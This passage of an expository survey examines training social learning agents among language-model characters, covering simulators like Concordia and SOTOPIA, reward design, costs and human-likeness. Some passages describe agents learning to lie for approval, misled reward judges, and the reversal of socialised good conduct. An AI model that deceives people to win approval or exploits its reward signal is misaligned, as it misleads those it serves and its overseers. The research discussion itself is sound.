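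The trained agents built the most, relative to trading houses or skill, under the mixed system. In Concordia, the game master acted as planner. When it aimed for equality, characters seemed to build more houses and trade more skill under one extreme, the utilitarian system. When it aimed for productivity, they seemed to build and trade more under the other extreme, the libertarian system.

The study can't establish why the trained agents' results differed from the characters'. The trained agents may have discovered which actions were rewarded, while the characters did what their prompts suggested people would do under such a government. But Dizaji, who calls the work exploratory, compared ratios of activities in one version and amounts in the other, and averaged the trained agents' results over two runs in which the planner had different goals. Still, a learner in a Concordia town would be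 the only inhabitant that responds to incentives by trial and error, so its designers shouldn't assume that its neighbours respond to a tax or a fine as it does.

### A contest with unfamiliar partners

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, to which 25 teams submitted agents. Each team wrote the software around the base model, and the organisers ran every agent on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better one.

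In each of the five settings, cooperation was generally beneficial, but participants had some reason not to cooperate. Friends with different tastes chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to join a strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In "resident" runs, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group. In "visitor" runs, the agent was in the minority among characters written by the organisers. Some of these were naively generous, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only with those who cooperated. A visitor has to work out the local customs and fit in, much as a learner would.

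The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then scored the agents on 14 new ones. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible score and 1 the best, the average was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' own baseline. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for them.

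The ranking at the top was close. The organisers used Elo ratings, as in chess, and the first-placed agent had 1588 points against 1564 for the fourth, which under the usual formula means it would win about 53% of their encounters. The fourth-placed agent then won the final round. These scores are of little use for judging today's much stronger models. Participants also reported that their agents had done markedly better on the practice scenarios, which matters more here. A learner could just as easily specialise in the towns it trains in, so its designers should keep some towns and characters back for testing.

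### Putting the learner in

Smith and colleagues describe each of their settings as a partially observable stochastic game without rewards. The description gives the possible states of the world, what each participant can observe and do, and the probabilities of what happens next, but not what anyone wants. The designers of Ada, the learner who let Isabella down earlier, need to specify four things to train her in such a world.

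- The state s contains the whole town: the grounded variables, the game master's memory, and every character's memory and components.
- Her observation o is what the game master sends her, for example "Isabella says that's fine, and turns back to the counter."
- Her action a is what she attempts, in words if she uses language.
- Her reward r is a number that the designers' reward function computes from what happened.

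The characters don't appear as separate players, because from Ada's side they are part of how the world responds. If b stands for everything the characters do in a step, the probability of reaching state s′ and observing o′ is

P(s′, o′ | s, a) = Σ over b of C(b | s) × G(s′, o′ | s, a, b)

C is the probability that the characters do b, given their memories, and G is the probability that the game master then produces this outcome. Together they form the transition function, which in a simpler task might describe how a ball bounces. The formula treats everyone as acting at once, and turn-taking complicates it without changing the idea.

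This works because the characters' base model stays fixed. If Isabella grows resentful, the state has changed, since her memory contains new sentences, but the transition function is the same. Standard training methods rely on a fixed transition function. If the designers also trained the characters, or put several learners in the same town, that function would change while Ada was learning it. Ada observes Isabella's words but not her memory, so she has to infer the resentment.

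### Three sources of reward

The reward could come from the world's own payoffs, such as the change in Ada's bank balance. Grounded variables make this reward easy to compute and hard to dispute. But Ada would then learn to be good to people only when it increased her payoff. The contest's designers arranged their worlds so that cooperation usually benefited the agent, but a town where kindness always did so would be a poor model of the real world.

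A judge model could instead read the record of what happened and score Ada's conduct. The contest used language models to turn events into scores, though each was tailored to its setting. A judge can reward honesty or tact, which a bank balance doesn't measure. But Ada would be learning to satisfy a judge she can't see, even when its scores are mistaken, and the people around her would matter only as far as they affected her score.

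The third source is an innate social drive that reads the characters' states. Each character gets a component that records how it currently feels about Ada, and a version of approval reward adds these up:

r = Σ over characters j of k × s × a × f

As in the earlier shorthand for Byrnes's drives, f is the character's feeling and s is positive for a friend. Here, a is how important Ada finds that character, and the extra factor k is 1 if the character is thinking about her and 0 otherwise. Because the simulation stores the feeling, the drive can respond to contempt behind a polite reply, which no innate circuit in a human could do directly. But the base model writes the feeling and the behaviour in separate calls, so the two might not match. For example, a character might record that it is content and then slam the door.

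A hypothetical case shows how the three differ. Ada promised to help decorate the café, worked a paid shift instead, and told Isabella she had been ill. A week later a neighbour tells Isabella the truth.

| Source of reward | On the day of the lie | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| World's payoffs | Positive: a day's wages | Zero, unless Isabella can cost her money |
| Judge that reads the whole record | Negative | Little change |
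| Judge that reads only the conversation | Positive: she sounded considerate | Negative, if Isabella confronts her |
| Drive that reads Isabella's feelings | Positive: Isabella is sympathetic | Strongly negative |

With the drive, what Ada learns depends on how heavily training discounts later rewards, so even a good drive can produce a liar if the discount factor γ is too low. Suppose that Isabella's sympathy is worth +3, her anger a week later −8, and an immediate confession −2. If each step is one hour and γ is 0.99, a reward 168 hours away counts for 18% of its value. The lie is then worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and Ada learns to lie. If γ is 0.999, the later anger keeps 85% of its value, the lie is worth about −3.8, and confessing is better.

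Designers can combine the sources, for instance by letting Ada earn money and also care what people think. They would then have to decide how much a friend's good opinion counts relative to money.

### A learner without words

Some learners may be robots, or agents with bodies in a simulated world, that perceive images and produce movements. The characters still run on text, so the simulation must turn their words, moods and actions into something the learner can see or hear, and turn the learner's movements into sentences for the characters. If a robot shoves a cup at Maria and the simulation reports only that it handed her the cup, Maria can't object to the shove.

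In *GRUtopia*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a simulated 3D city for robots with language-model residents. The residents query a database of every object, its properties and its position relative to other objects, which the simulator maintains, instead of looking at the scene. A robot gets camera images and chooses among 12 actions, such as moving forward 2 metres, turning left or stopping. For social tasks it has one more action, "Ask", for questioning a resident about an unclear request in up to three rounds of dialogue.

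Human testers picked out the object a resident described at least 96% of the time, whichever of three base models the resident ran on. The robots did badly at the social task; in the final test, the best agent found the right object in 12.5% of attempts, compared with 22% for the best agent in a similar task that gave a clear description and didn't require asking. Much of the difficulty had nothing to do with conversation. Even when the software computed a humanoid robot's path, the robot reached its destination in a furnished house only 58% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran existing models in the city and didn't train them there.

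The database also makes the residents unlike people in that they know where everything is. *InfiniteWorld* (2024), which presents a rival simulator, raises this objection and proposes residents that learn about their surroundings by exploring. The objection is a good one, because a learner whose neighbours are never wrong about where the chair is would have no reason to doubt directions or to correct anyone. GRUtopia's residents also mainly assign tasks and answer questions, so a robot could learn to get information from them but could hardly learn to be liked.

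### Waiting for replies

Even a quick, two-second reply would last 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, for a learner that lives 1,000 times faster than a person. The simulation can pause the learner during the wait, but training still takes longer.

How much longer depends on the number of calls. The 3,000 hours of conversation that would need 125 days with live people amount to 360,000 exchanges if each lasts 30 seconds. With one 2-second call per exchange, they would take just over 8 days, about as long as Byrnes estimates for the rest of the upbringing. But a Concordia turn needs several calls, and some have to wait for others. For example, the game master can't write the event before the character has attempted something. Vezhnevets and colleagues identify these waits as the library's main bottleneck. With five consecutive calls per exchange, the conversations would take 42 days.

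Running copies of the learner in parallel saves much of this time. Ten copies in ten towns finish in about 4 days, and while one waits for a reply, the hardware can work on another. Copies can't speed up a long friendship with Isabella, which has to happen in order, as it would with a live person. Smaller base models can, because they reply faster. At half a second per call, a single learner would finish in about 10 days instead of 42.

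Simulating the town's daily life takes longer than simulating the conversations. If 25 characters each make a decision every 15 minutes for 20 simulated years, and each decision takes 10 seconds to compute, the simulation takes 81 days when all the characters decide at once and more than five years when they take turns. The 2023 version of Concordia can run turns at the same time, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this often produces inconsistencies. Larger populations aren't feasible without shortcuts. *GenWorld* (2026), a simulation of the Japanese city of Higashihiroshima, estimates that 200,000 characters would need 19.2 million model calls for a single day.

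Cost follows the same pattern. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In this example, the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 60 per call. A small model costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, and a large one costs $3 and $15. These prices are round figures for illustration.

| | Calls | Small model | Large model |
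|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 hours of conversation | 1.8 million | $400 | $12,400 |
| 20 years of daily life for 25 characters | 88 million | $20,000 | $600,000 |

Running copies of the learner in separate towns saves time but not money, because each town must be paid for, as must every failed training run. The easiest way to save money is to simulate less. Concordia's game master can run the town in hourly steps and hand over to a second game master with shorter steps when something, such as a conversation, needs more detail. Hourly steps cut the cost of simulating daily life to a quarter.

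Small models save more, by a factor of about 30 at these prices. But the model that had trouble with the broken window handle was small, and if a town's base model mixes up who knew what, Ada may be blamed for promises she kept.

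## Has any agent learned its social behaviour from such characters?

Ada is hypothetical, but several research groups have trained real agents on conversations with or between simulated people. Most of these agents are language models that had already learned a great deal about people from text, so their results are weaker evidence about a learner that has to acquire its social motives from scratch.

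### Private goals and seven scores

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of short social encounters that other researchers now use for training. It combines 90 scenarios with 40 characters, who have personalities, occupations and secrets. Two characters meet, each with a goal that the other can't see. In one scenario, an antique chair is on sale for $100, and the buyer wants to pay $80 while the seller wants to get $90. On each turn, a character can speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave, and an encounter lasts up to 20 turns. Friends know everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers know nothing.

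Afterwards a judge model, originally GPT-4, scores each character on seven dimensions. Zhou and colleagues had people rate 200 of the conversations too, and calculated how closely the two sets of ratings agreed. These are the correlations for characters played by language models:

| Dimension | Range | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the private goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.62 |
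| Effect on the relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0 to 10 | 0.33 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 |

GPT-4 also tended to give higher scores than the human raters, especially for social rules and secrets. A learner trained on these scores would get a fairly reliable signal about whether it achieved its goal, but a poor one about whether it behaved badly in the process.

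### Training on the scores

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, used these encounters to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. It first imitated conversations in which GPT models played both characters. A judge model then read each finished conversation and estimated how much each line had contributed to the outcome:

reward for a line = G × A

G is the score for the whole conversation, and A is the line's share of the credit, from 0 to 1. If the buyer got the chair and scored 9, a line with A = 2/3 would earn 6. The researchers calculated each line's score for the private goal, the relationship and the knowledge gained, put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them. They then trained a reward model to predict each line's average from the conversation up to that line.

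During reinforcement learning, the learner received an unfinished conversation, wrote the next line and immediately got the reward model's score. The partner's actual reply had no effect on the reward. The learner got information about the consequences of its lines only through the judge's assessment of earlier conversations. On the harder scenarios, it scored 7.81 for goal achievement when the judge could see the whole conversation, but 6.69 when the judge had to score each line without seeing what followed, which was no improvement over imitation (6.76).

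One variant came close to a social drive. Yu and colleagues rewarded a learner only for its effect on the relationship, and it achieved its private goals as well as a learner rewarded only for those goals (7.24 against 7.21). This is limited support for approval reward, because Zhou and colleagues describe most of their scenarios as fundamentally cooperative, and getting on well with people is useful in such scenarios. The result doesn't show what the learner would do where getting on well isn't useful.

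People checked the results by rating conversations, though they didn't take part in them:

| Training method | Judge model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the private goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Full SOTOPIA-RL reward | 7.81 | 5.89 |

The human raters also preferred the full method to SOTOPIA-π, but by half as much as the judge did. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the judge's scores by 0.60 points but the human scores hardly at all. Yu and colleagues argue that the learner wasn't exploiting the judge's mistakes, because the gains held up with five judge models and five partner models. That is good evidence that it didn't merely adapt to one model. But language models may all favour some behaviour that people don't, and the human scores suggest that some of the improvement came from learning such behaviour.

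### A society the learner never joined

Characters can also produce training material for a learner that never interacts with them. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) created three societies of 100 characters, with each society running on a different OpenAI model. A character answered a controversial question, its neighbours rated the answer and explained what was wrong with it, and the character revised it. The characters remembered their earlier answers, which helped keep their opinions consistent. Other simulated observers rated how well each answer fitted social values and how engaging it was.

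The learner, a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca, trained on 169,000 examples from the records. It learned to prefer highly rated answers, then to write criticism like the neighbours', and finally to criticise and correct a bad answer. For the first and last of these tasks, the ratings entered the quantity that training minimises:

loss = L(best) + λ × Σ max(0, L(best) − L(i) + (r(best) − r(i)) × M)

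L is lower for answers the learner is more likely to give, r is an answer's rating, and λ and M are constants. The sum runs over the worse answers to the same question. Each one adds a penalty until the learner favours the best answer over it by a margin that increases with the difference in their ratings. An answer the neighbours rated very low therefore has a stronger effect than one they rated as mediocre.

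Human raters scored the learner's answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted social values. On ordinary questions, the average rose from 5.49 to 7.35. On an adversarial test, which adds a bad answer to the end of each question, it rose from 2.52 to 8.23, close to ChatGPT's 8.43. This second gain is less surprising given that, in the last stage of training, the learner practises correcting a bad answer it has just been shown. Without that stage, the adversarial score was 6.59.

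It is also hard to tell how much the society itself contributed. Liu and colleagues trained most of the rival methods on the same records, so those comparisons mainly test the training method. However, they report that records from interacting characters gave better results than answers from characters without memories. Either way, the learner learned which answers a group approves of, but never experienced the later consequences of its own behaviour, such as having to face someone a week after lying to them.

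### Assistants and simulated users

Training is closer to real interaction when the learner gets replies. For AI assistants, these can come from a user simulator, a language model that plays the human side of the conversation. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to play users who wanted help with a document, a program or a maths problem but didn't fully spell out their goals. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, another small language model.

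To score one of the learner's replies, the software continued the conversation for a few turns, several times over, and averaged the results:

reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

A judge model rated the interactivity. In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote one that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model first asked what the user wanted. A judge that rated only the immediate reply scored the finished-looking function higher. The forward-looking reward was higher for the question, because the simulated user's answer led to a program that worked.

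Wu and colleagues then tested the learner with 201 people, who wrote a document with an assistant over at least eight turns. The assistant was the trained model, the untrained model, or an untrained model with instructions to ask questions. Training raised user satisfaction by 17.6%, and participants spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

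This is the best evidence so far that practice with a simulated person can improve an agent's behaviour towards real ones. However, the learner also picked up a tendency to ask too much. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but gave a direct answer to only 72% of the clear questions, down from 90%. The study compared the learner only with models that had no such training, so it can't show how much the results depended on the choice of simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) takes up that question.

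UserRL (2025) also trains assistants with simulated users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a survey of "text world models", which predict in words how the world will respond to an action. A simulated user fits this definition because it predicts a person's reply, just as Isabella and her neighbours are part of the transition function in Ada's town. In CollabLLM, though, the reward does not include the user's opinion of the assistant, so the assistant can learn to be useful without caring what the user thinks of it.

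### What these learners knew already

The text used to pretrain Qwen and Llama already contained many descriptions of promises, apologies and grudges. Either model could have explained why Isabella would be hurt if nobody came to help with the decorations, so the later training mostly had to make them act on such knowledge more often. Its success doesn't show that characters could have supplied the knowledge, or that their reactions could make an agent start to care about anyone. If Qwen apologises gracefully after this training, it may be imitating people in its pretraining text.

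Byrnes's learner would instead have to form its social motives from experience. To test whether characters can support that process, researchers need a learner whose concern for others couldn't have come from text.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar et al., 2025) also used language models as the learners, but its reward is instructive. The agents played a version of *Among Us*, in which crewmates try to identify an impostor who is killing them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject. Before the discussion and after each message, the software prompts every crewmate for the vote it would cast. A speaker earns a reward when its message makes the other crewmates more certain of the real impostor's identity. Crewmates also train to predict who the impostor is from what they hear.

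The untrained model often voted out the wrong player. With these rewards, crewmates won twice as often as with standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained models over four times their size. The crewmates learned to accuse suspects and cite evidence without examples of people playing the game.

An approval reward could use the same technique by asking Isabella what she thinks of Ada after each remark. But *Among Us* has a correct answer, so a crewmate can't earn the reward by convincing the others of something false. There is no correct answer to check Isabella's opinion against, so Ada could improve it by deceiving her. The crewmates also learned together, whereas the characters in Ada's town would stay fixed.

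### Learners that don't start from a language model

A reinforcement learner without a language model can't understand talkative characters. It could learn what words mean from experience, but existing methods need thousands of episodes that pair language with events, so it learns nothing from advice it hears only once.

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, avoid this problem by giving the language model a limited job. Their agent plays ten simple video games made of coloured squares, and has to discover the rules. It keeps 20 candidate theories, each a small program that says, for example, that yellow squares are deadly and that the player wins by removing the green ones. Before playing, it may get one message of advice from a previous player, human or artificial. It judges each theory T by Bayes' rule:

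P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

P(T) is higher for simpler theories. P(E | T) is the probability of the agent's own experience E if the theory is true, and the agent estimates it by running the theory as a game. P(L | T) is the probability that a player who believed the theory would have written the message L, and the agent uses the language model to estimate it. Suppose the agent starts with two equally likely theories, that yellow is deadly and that it isn't, and that someone who believes the first is 20 times as likely to write "avoid yellow" as someone who believes the second. After reading the message, the agent puts the probability that yellow is deadly at 20/21, or about 95%, without losing a life to find out.

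Colas and colleagues compared the agent with 120 human players, some of whom received the same advice. Advice helped both people and agents avoid dangerous experiments and make important discoveries sooner. People and agents also successfully passed knowledge to each other. So an agent that learns about a world from experience can still benefit from advice, using a language model to interpret it.

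This learning involves little social interaction, however. The adviser writes one message and never sees what the agent does with it. The agent learns about squares and has no reason to please the adviser or repay the help. The formula has no term for an adviser who lies, although experience can outweigh bad advice. The language model also supplies some knowledge of people, since it estimates what a person with a given belief would say.

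In robotics and in other games, language models have more often supplied rewards than acted as social partners. Sarkar and colleagues cite two studies, by Hu and Sadigh and by Kwon and colleagues, in which a language model rewarded a separate network for following a particular strategy. In *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) describe Eureka, a system in which a language model kept rewriting a reward function until a simulated robotic hand could spin a pen. A robot trained this way learns the behaviour that the language model's reward function favours, but it has no social partner.

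The same survey covers an experiment by Bhoopchand and colleagues with something like a built-in social tendency. Their learner had to find its way around a virtual world by following an expert, who sometimes disappeared. Agents that simply imitated the expert were lost once it had gone. The learner could carry on alone when it had a memory, a bias towards attending to the expert, and practice in varied worlds with an expert who came and went. The attentional bias resembles the innate detectors in Byrnes's account, but the expert was only a guide and had no opinion of the learner.

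### The missing experiment

No published study appears to describe an agent with innate social drives that grew up among language-model characters. In August 2024, Hillier and colleagues also found little work that combined the separate techniques of social learning in a single embodied agent. A relevant experiment may still exist under another description, because the literature on game-playing and robotic learners is large and researchers in those fields rarely describe their work in terms of social drives.

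*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a theory paper, is the most recent work to come close without qualifying. It studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The agent counts how often its surroundings have rewarded each choice and adjusts its behaviour to match. The paper calls this socialisation if the rewards reflect human judgements.

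A small example shows how such learning can be reversed. Suppose the agent starts with one imaginary success for each choice, and people then reward good conduct 98 times and the task twice. It breaks the rule in 3 of 102 cases, or about 3%. Its developers then move it to a training environment that rewards only the task. After ten rewards there, it breaks the rule 12% of the time, and after 96 it does so half the time. With ten times as much experience of people, it would take ten times as many rewards to reach the halfway point, which matches the paper's general result that deeper socialisation takes proportionally longer to reverse. Violations still become more common well before the reversal, and an agent that forgets old experience is easier to corrupt.

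Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, and propose one with a language model. Their agents have no companions and receive human judgements only as rewards. The work is still relevant to a simulated upbringing, because Brennan and colleagues warn that a badly designed environment can socialise an agent towards bad behaviour as effectively as a good one can towards good behaviour.

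Each of these projects has some of the parts that the missing experiment would need:

| | Starts without a language model's knowledge of people | Others respond to it during training | Reward depends on what others think of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | No | No, a reward model scores each line | Partly, through a judge's rating of the relationship |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | No, the ratings are of characters' answers |
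| Wu and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Sarkar and colleagues | No | Yes | No, on whom they suspect |
| Colas and colleagues | Partly, a language model reads the advice | No | No |
| Brennan and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

Researchers could start small by putting a reinforcement learner in a Concordia town, giving it a language model only for understanding and producing speech, and rewarding it according to how the characters feel about it. They would need to train a second learner without this reward, to see what it picks up from the language model alone. A third could receive the characters' feelings in random order, so that its rewards no longer depended on how it had treated anyone. If only the first learner came to keep its promises, the characters' reactions would be the likely cause.

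## How closely do the characters behave like people?

An agent trained with language-model characters learns how those characters react, so how closely they resemble people limits what the method can achieve. The most favourable evidence that they resemble people comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

### Passing for a person

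Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each judge had a split screen, with a person on one side and a program on the other, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The researchers counted how often the judges picked the program:

| Program | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
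| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | not tested | 23% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |

The persona was a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The prompt without the persona told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave some background, such as recent news. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's success. The researchers had tried five prompts and seven models and kept the combinations that worked best, so an average villager's persona would probably do less well.

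A year earlier, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a weaker result on an easier test, in which each judge talked to one partner at a time. Judges identified GPT-4 as human in 54% of their conversations with it, and real people as human in 67%.

However, a perfect copy of the human players would win only half the time, while GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time. Its messages must have differed from real ones in ways that fitted the judges' idea of a human. Many judges said they based their choice on the writing style, such as a typo, or on how smoothly the conversation went. As in Smallville, a character could be more convincing than real people without behaving like them.

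Most judges made small talk, which rarely exposed the program. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the other side would react, or told it to ignore its instructions. A learner early in its training would say and do strange things all the time, so it would often put the characters around it in the situations where judges could most easily tell a program from a person.

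### Predicting one person's answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the interview project that followed Smallville, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate 1,052 real U.S. adults, whereas GPT-4.5's persona was not modeled on a particular person. Each participant talked to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects like politics, religion and family. To simulate a participant, the software puts the interview transcript in the prompt and instructs a language model to answer as that person.

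People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. They repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, which makes 79.5% a more sensible target than 100%. In 2024 the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second attempts, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study that uses similar agents to assess Canada's AI strategy. Park and colleagues have since rewritten their paper with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and the figures are now:

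| What the prediction used | Matching answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| A one-paragraph self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The right-hand column makes the simulations look better than they are, because always choosing the most common answer would already score 75%. Simulations based on the interview close half of the gap between that score and people's own consistency, and those based on both the interview and survey answers close two-thirds of it. That is still a real achievement, because the model was not given the person's answers to the questions it had to predict.

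The second row is worrying for anyone building a town, because Smallville's characters also started from one paragraph each, and in this test a paragraph helped very little. A town can work without two-hour interviews, since its characters don't have to copy real people. But a short persona evidently leaves the base model to fill in most of a person's opinions, and the results tend to differ from real populations in several ways, including how much people vary.

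The participants also played five well-known economic games for real money, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. Simulations that had the interview and the survey did no better in these games than those that knew only a person's demographic details. Their average errors were 0.29 and 0.27 respectively, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempts. The simulated players tended to choose whatever earned them the most, which in such games usually means sharing less than real people do. Of everything Park and colleagues measured, these games come closest to how a neighbour would treat Ada.

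### The same errands for people and for simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) directly compares how people and user simulators behave in conversation, which questionnaires and games don't show. It uses τ-bench, a standard test for customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays a customer with an errand, such as returning an air purifier or changing a flight. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, collecting three conversations per task, and then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The people and the simulators all dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

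Twenty-seven of the simulators were role-playing simulators, which are ordinary chat models prompted to act as the customer. They included GPT models from 3.5 to 5.1, Claude models from 3 to 4.5, Gemini models from 2.0 to 3.1, and open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4. The other four were models specially trained to imitate people. None of the 31 was as recent as Claude Opus 5.5.

The researchers compared behaviour on four dimensions: communication style, how the customer gives information, how the customer asks for and expresses clarity or doubt, and reactions to errors. Within each dimension they counted several simple features. They then scored a simulator on each feature with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

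Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's figure, H is the human figure, and min picks the smaller of the two. People wrote replies of three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, and GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. Its score for short replies is therefore 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7 out of 100. The same calculation for some of GPT-4o's other habits gives:

| Feature | GPT-4o | People | Dice |
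|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% | 7 |
| Turns with a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 49.0% | 15.3% | 48 |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | 67 |
| Turns that switch to a different request or approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | 61 |

The score depends only on the ratio of the simulator's rate to people's rate. A simulator that does something half as often as people, or twice as often, gets 67. A rare habit counts as much as a common one, so a simulator can lose many points over something that comes up once in a hundred turns.

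In one transcript, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the human customer with the air purifier typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, given the same task, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. The people were also more accusatory than any simulator. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight reservation in another task, the person replied "No" and then wrote twice that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o apologised and suggested adding the bags to a different booking in the meantime.

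### An index of likeness

To get a single number, the researchers averaged the four dimension scores with two other quantities:

index = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + survey agreement) / 6

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured, within each group, how far the agent's success rate with the simulator differed from its success rate with people. Survey agreement is how closely the models' ratings of the conversations matched those of the human customers, who afterwards rated the agent on matters like efficiency, smoothness and whether they would use it again.

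People scored 92.9 when the researchers compared one batch of human conversations with another, so this is the realistic maximum. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-5.1 got 70.9, Claude Opus 4 got 58.4 and GPT-3.5 got 58.0. Communication style was by far the weakest dimension. No simulator scored above 60.8 on it, compared with 87.4 for people.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the chat models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with some of them. The simulated customers made its job easier by giving all the necessary details at the start and staying patient when it made mistakes. Any agent learning among similar characters would face the same easy conditions, though how they would affect its training is a separate question.

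The ratings may matter even more for approval reward. Compared with the customers, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by more than half the scale and its overall performance higher by 18% of the scale. A judge model that estimated Isabella's feelings with the same bias would credit Ada with approval that nobody felt.

Automatic rewards did no better. τ-bench counts a task as successful if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the right state, much as Concordia could check Ada's bank balance. The human customers considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A designer who wanted Ada to satisfy people therefore couldn't rely on the grounded variables to tell whether she had.

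The human data has weaknesses too. The participants were acting, and someone who has really lost their luggage may be angrier. They all lived in the United States, and 89% said English was their main language. The researchers kept only the conversations that a judge model approved. When one researcher labelled 51 conversations by hand, the judge had wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones, so the filter may have removed some of the more unusual human behaviour. The reaction scores count irritable or evasive wording anywhere in the conversation, whether or not it followed an error. Most of these problems tend to make people look calmer or more alike than they are, so the true gap between the characters and people could be wider.

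Prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person lowered its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks where the researchers tried it. The prompt told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of its turns with polite words fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the model expressed no more emotion than before. A persona can evidently persuade a judge, as GPT-4.5's did in the Turing test, without bringing the model's habits closer to people's, because a judge needs only a few convincing signs, while the index counts how often each one appears.

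### Knowing about people and acting like one

*SimBench*, a benchmark built from surveys and experiments, measures something closer to knowledge. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, covering moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality and more, with participants from over 130 countries. The model has to predict what share of a group chose each option. The score is

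S = 100 × (1 − d(P, Q) / d(P, U))

P is the real distribution of answers, Q is the model's prediction, and U gives every option the same share. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than equal shares scores 0.

Suppose that 80% of people would forgive a friend who broke a promise and 20% wouldn't. Equal shares are off by 0.3. A model that predicts 65% is off by 0.15 and scores 50. A model that predicts that everyone would forgive is off by 0.2 and scores only 33, although it got the majority right. (The published scores divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really are evenly split.)

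Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than a prediction that gives every answer an equal share. The models date from early 2025 or before, and larger ones did better, so newer ones may well do better too. Giving models more time to reason didn't help. Instruction tuning helped on questions where people mostly agree but hurt on questions where they are divided, because it concentrates a model's predictions on fewer answers.

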